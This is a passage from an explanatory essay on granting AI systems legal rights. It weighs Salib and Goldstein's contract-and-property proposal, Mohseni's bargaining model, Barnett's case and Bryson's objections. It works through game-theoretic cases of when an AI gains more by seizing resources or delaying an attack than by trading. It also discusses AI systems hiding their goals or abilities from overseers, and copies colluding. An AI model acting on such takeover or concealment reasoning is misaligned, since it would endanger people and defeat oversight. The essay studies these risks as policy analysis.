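Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time and use that time for its own goals. Under current law, the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, or the AI's owner could take it. The right to sue matters because people could otherwise threaten to destroy the AI unless it worked for nothing.

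Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce small contracts, and each one leaves both sides better off. In the article's model, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

That sum counts a trade in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is often wrong. If each trade counts for 0.9 of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so no number of trades would reach 5,000. Each trade would have to count for at least 99.94% of the one before. Two sides that traded every day would meet that condition if they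 valued next year at about 80% of this year, which is not very demanding. So the argument can still hold with discounting, provided that trades are frequent or large compared with what an attacker could seize.

Whether an AI system gains more from peace than from attacking also depends on its chance of winning. Suppose endless trade is worth 30 to the system, a successful seizure is worth 50 and a failed one is worth nothing. A seizure with a 50% chance of success is worth 25 on average, and one with a 90% chance is worth 45, so attacking is worth more to the system than trade once the chance exceeds 60%. If people's work became less useful and endless trade were worth only 10, any chance above 20% would make an attack worthwhile.

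An AI system that is growing stronger could do better still by waiting to attack. Suppose its chance of success is 50% now but will be 90% after five more trades. If it attacks after those trades, it can expect about 12 from trade and 27 from the seizure, or 39 in all, more than the 30 it would expect from permanent peace. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the conflict would come at once, so at worst rights would postpone it. But they concede that a postponed war could be worse, because people might have won the early one.

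Even when trade is worth more than war, peace is not certain, because the two sides are in an assurance game, where each does best to cooperate only if the other is likely enough to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side and the other pay-offs stay as they were, a side should cooperate when it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If trade is worth only 5,001, it would need to be 99.9% sure of the other's cooperation. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone. People would give up the profit from AI systems' unpaid work, which shows good faith more convincingly than a promise.

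There is some evidence that trade keeps people from fighting. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But unlike the people in these studies, AI systems might copy themselves or become far more capable within a few years. Trade can also fail to prevent a war when one side fears another's growing power. Germany and Britain were major trading partners in 1914, and Salib and Goldstein themselves cite the First World War as a possible example of a war caused by that fear.

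### What people would have left to sell

Both sides of a trade need something to offer. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her tax return in half an hour, faster than any accountant. She would still gain by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay people to look after its computers, if it was short of chips and would otherwise have to use some of its chips to steer repair robots.

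The argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

People could also keep trading on very bad terms. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is worth 40% of the resources to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if the AI's chance of winning is 95%, war is worth 76% to the AI and 4% to people, and a treaty that left people with 5% would be better than war for both sides.

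### What a bargain guarantees

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will split what they can make together. Each side has a disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those points.

Suppose people and an AI system can make 10 together and 2 each alone. If people get *x*, the product of the two sides' gains is (*x* − 2)(8 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 5, so they split the 10 equally. Now suppose the AI alone could make 9 and people alone could make nothing. The product becomes *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.5, so people get 0.5 and the AI gets 9.5. Both still do better than they would alone, but if people had 2 before the AI existed, they have lost three-quarters of it.

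Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses this reasoning to test the hope that people and AI will always need each other. Biologists use "mutualism" to mean a relationship that benefits both species. Supporters of this hope include the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid jobs, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argues that people who remain indispensable keep their bargaining power. Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, rather than with war as Salib and Goldstein do.

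In his model, people and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI cares nothing for people, the share of resources it gives them will be at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. An AI that could produce 70% as much alone would therefore give up no more than 30% of the resources. People may not need that much, because AI helps them do more with what they have. If it made resources four times as productive in their hands, they could live as well as before on a quarter of the resources. Trade could then keep them at that level only until the AI could produce 75% as much without them.

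By this reasoning, comparative advantage is not enough. It shows that people add something to what the AI produces, but they have to add at least as much as they need. Even if they did, an AI that needed people but could bargain much harder might pay them only enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before.

People could also get better terms by threatening to cause the AI losses if talks broke down. If they could destroy 30% of what it produces, they could secure the quarter they need, even if the AI no longer needed their work. But if its output grew tenfold and the amount they could destroy stayed the same, that amount would be only 3% of the total.

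Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures this as the weight the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. If people still need a quarter of the resources, the minimum weight for the AI to leave them that share rises from about 28% to 80% to 98% as its output per unit of resources rises from 1 to 10 to 100. He warns that the exact percentages depend on the units, though the weight rises towards 100% in any units. This trend assumes that the AI can never satisfy its goals, because such a system gives up more by leaving resources to people as it becomes more productive.

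Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that as AI systems improve they will need people less and bargain harder, and that people's threats will weaken. But AI systems might still need people if new kinds of human work keep appearing. An AI might also leave people alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then be no worse off than before. In the example above, if people could still make 2 alone while the AI made 9, they would have no reason to accept any deal it could offer, because the two sides would make 11 apart and only 10 together. The danger comes from an AI that can take the land and energy people would need to live without it, or outbid them for those resources.

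Butler's comparison of people with horses now looks less comforting. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

### Terms that might last

Salib and Goldstein disagree with Mohseni less than their titles suggest. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would not restrain an AI system so powerful that it had nothing to gain or fear from people. They think only an extraordinarily powerful system would reach that point. Mohseni shows that people could end up worse off than before even with much less powerful systems, and even if the peace held.

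Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. An AI system with money of its own would have something to lose, so a court could fine it. The fine would have to reflect how much the offence had helped the system escape control, because it might have done no immediate harm.

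Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is. He also recommends that people secure commitments about the future while they can still halt development, because their bargaining position would be weaker later. But a rule that halted any system above a certain level of ability would give every capable system, including well-meaning ones, a reason to hide its ability.

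Penalties would also have to outweigh the advantage of selfishness. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave 10% of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. If inspectors catch half the selfish systems and take 10% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is only 5%, so selfish systems still grow faster and gradually replace the others. The inspectors would have to take more than 20% to prevent this. If the inspectors were AI systems from the same population, they would get worse at detecting selfish systems as selfishness spread among them, so Mohseni wants inspectors from outside that population.

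In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that rights would make AI systems more honest. A system that expects people to reprogram it if they discover its real goals has a strong reason to hide them, and less reason if it can pursue them lawfully. He gives the example of an AI with roughly human abilities whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would do better to buy and manufacture them openly than to steal them and risk deactivation. Barnett would also keep technical controls.

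A commenter replied that wherever the law draws the line, some systems will look for ways to cross it in secret. In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would still end up with 1.2 times its wealth, and it would expect a loss only if the chance of being caught were above 50%. Barnett's argument is persuasive about ordinary theft and fraud, which are easier to detect. But giving an AI system property to lose doesn't help investigators find out what it has done.

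It is also unclear who the other party would be. If a court fined one AI agent, a copy with the same goals might already hold the money. Some of the July agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs for others, so punishing one might not deter the rest. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker, but do not settle how the law should count them. A court would need to decide this before it could enforce even a simple contract.

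Voting would make this problem much worse. If each copy of an AI model had a vote, a company that could run 20 million copies would control every election in a country of 10 million human voters. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, but they note that foreign companies can make contracts in countries where they have no vote. AI systems could likewise make contracts without a share in government, under laws that people make and can change.

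### The case for keeping robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects even this limited status. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people should answer for what robots do because people design, build and own them and set their goals. She used "slave" to mean a servant that someone can own without wronging anyone, though she later regretted the word because of its history. She also argued that treating robots as people would take time and concern away from real people and let the robots' makers avoid responsibility.

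In later work she added that a machine's designers partly determine whether people owe it anything. If we would owe something to a certain kind of machine, we can choose not to build it. For example, she thinks companies should make robots whose memories owners can back up, so that nobody has to choose between saving a robot and saving a person.

Bryson also warned in 2017, with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, that companies could hide behind robots with legal personhood. Suppose a delivery company makes an AI system the legal operator of its vans. One van causes an accident that costs a cyclist $2 million, but the AI system has only $10,000. If the law holds only the AI system responsible, the cyclist gets $10,000 and the company keeps its profits. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the company liable or requiring insurance.

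The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the EU did not adopt the idea. The Pro-Human AI Declaration rejects legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems incapable of sentience and bar them from owning property.

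These laws could block much of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because state law mostly governs contracts, property and injury claims in the United States. But they may not entirely prevent AI systems from doing business. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system could already control a limited liability company with no human members, though other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it.

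Bryson's position is simpler and safer as long as people can build useful machines with no aims of their own, because nobody would need to bargain with them. But developers do not fully control what their systems learn to pursue, as the July incident showed, so a system may not behave like a tool even if people call it one. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is best seen as a fallback for that situation. It would be a poor reason to build misaligned systems, since their model does not guarantee people's safety once those systems exist.

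### Could servitude wrong a machine?

Salib and Goldstein's case for rights doesn't depend on whether an AI system can suffer, but others think this could matter a great deal. If a system had interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for it, making it work forever without pay or a way to leave might wrong it.

Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests. Some philosophers think a being's treatment matters morally if it has conscious experience, others think it must also be able to feel pleasure or pain, and others think having desires or goals is enough. Scientists also disagree about what produces consciousness, with some theories that would allow it in a computer and others that tie it to living brains or bodies. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence of whether it has any, because it learned to produce them from human writing.

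Barnett's moral argument relies on the view that having goals is enough for a being to matter morally. He argues that if what matters is whether beings get what they want, it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of an equally sophisticated AI system. This would support far more freedom for AI systems than his argument about honesty does. It would also let a company create new claims on everyone else's resources by copying a program that has goals, which seems a good reason to doubt that having goals is enough.

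Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, finds disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the way people exploit machine intelligence. He would like alignment to help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them. The comparison is imperfect, because the people empires exploited plainly had interests, and whether machines have any is disputed. But it is a useful warning, since slaveholders and colonial companies profited from denying that their victims' interests counted, and AI companies would have a similar financial reason to conclude that their products have no interests.

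A designer might try to avoid the problem by building a machine that loves to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that this need not be wrong, because a robot that wants to do the laundry gets what it wants by doing it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree, arguing that people who create a being with the same moral standing as themselves should give it self-respect and the freedom to question the values they gave it. On Pettit's account, too, a contented servant can be dominated. The machine's owner might also be able to rewrite its wishes, which slaveholders could not do to the people they enslaved.

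This argument makes the case against servitude hard to reconcile with human safety. People want to be able to correct a machine's goals because those goals may be dangerous, but if the machine has interests, that ability makes them its masters. They could still justify keeping some of this power while they cannot verify what the machine would do without it. Society restricts dangerous people too, but it owes them regular reviews and no more restriction than safety requires. If there were good evidence that an AI system had interests, it would be hard to justify denying it the same protections.

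Some precautions are easy to take. In 2025 Anthropic let certain Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and it promised to preserve its released models after they were retired. People can switch off a preserved model without destroying it, and could restart it if they later found that it had interests. This would not fully protect a system with an interest in continuing to run, but people could keep the off-switch and still reverse some of the harm if they had been wrong.
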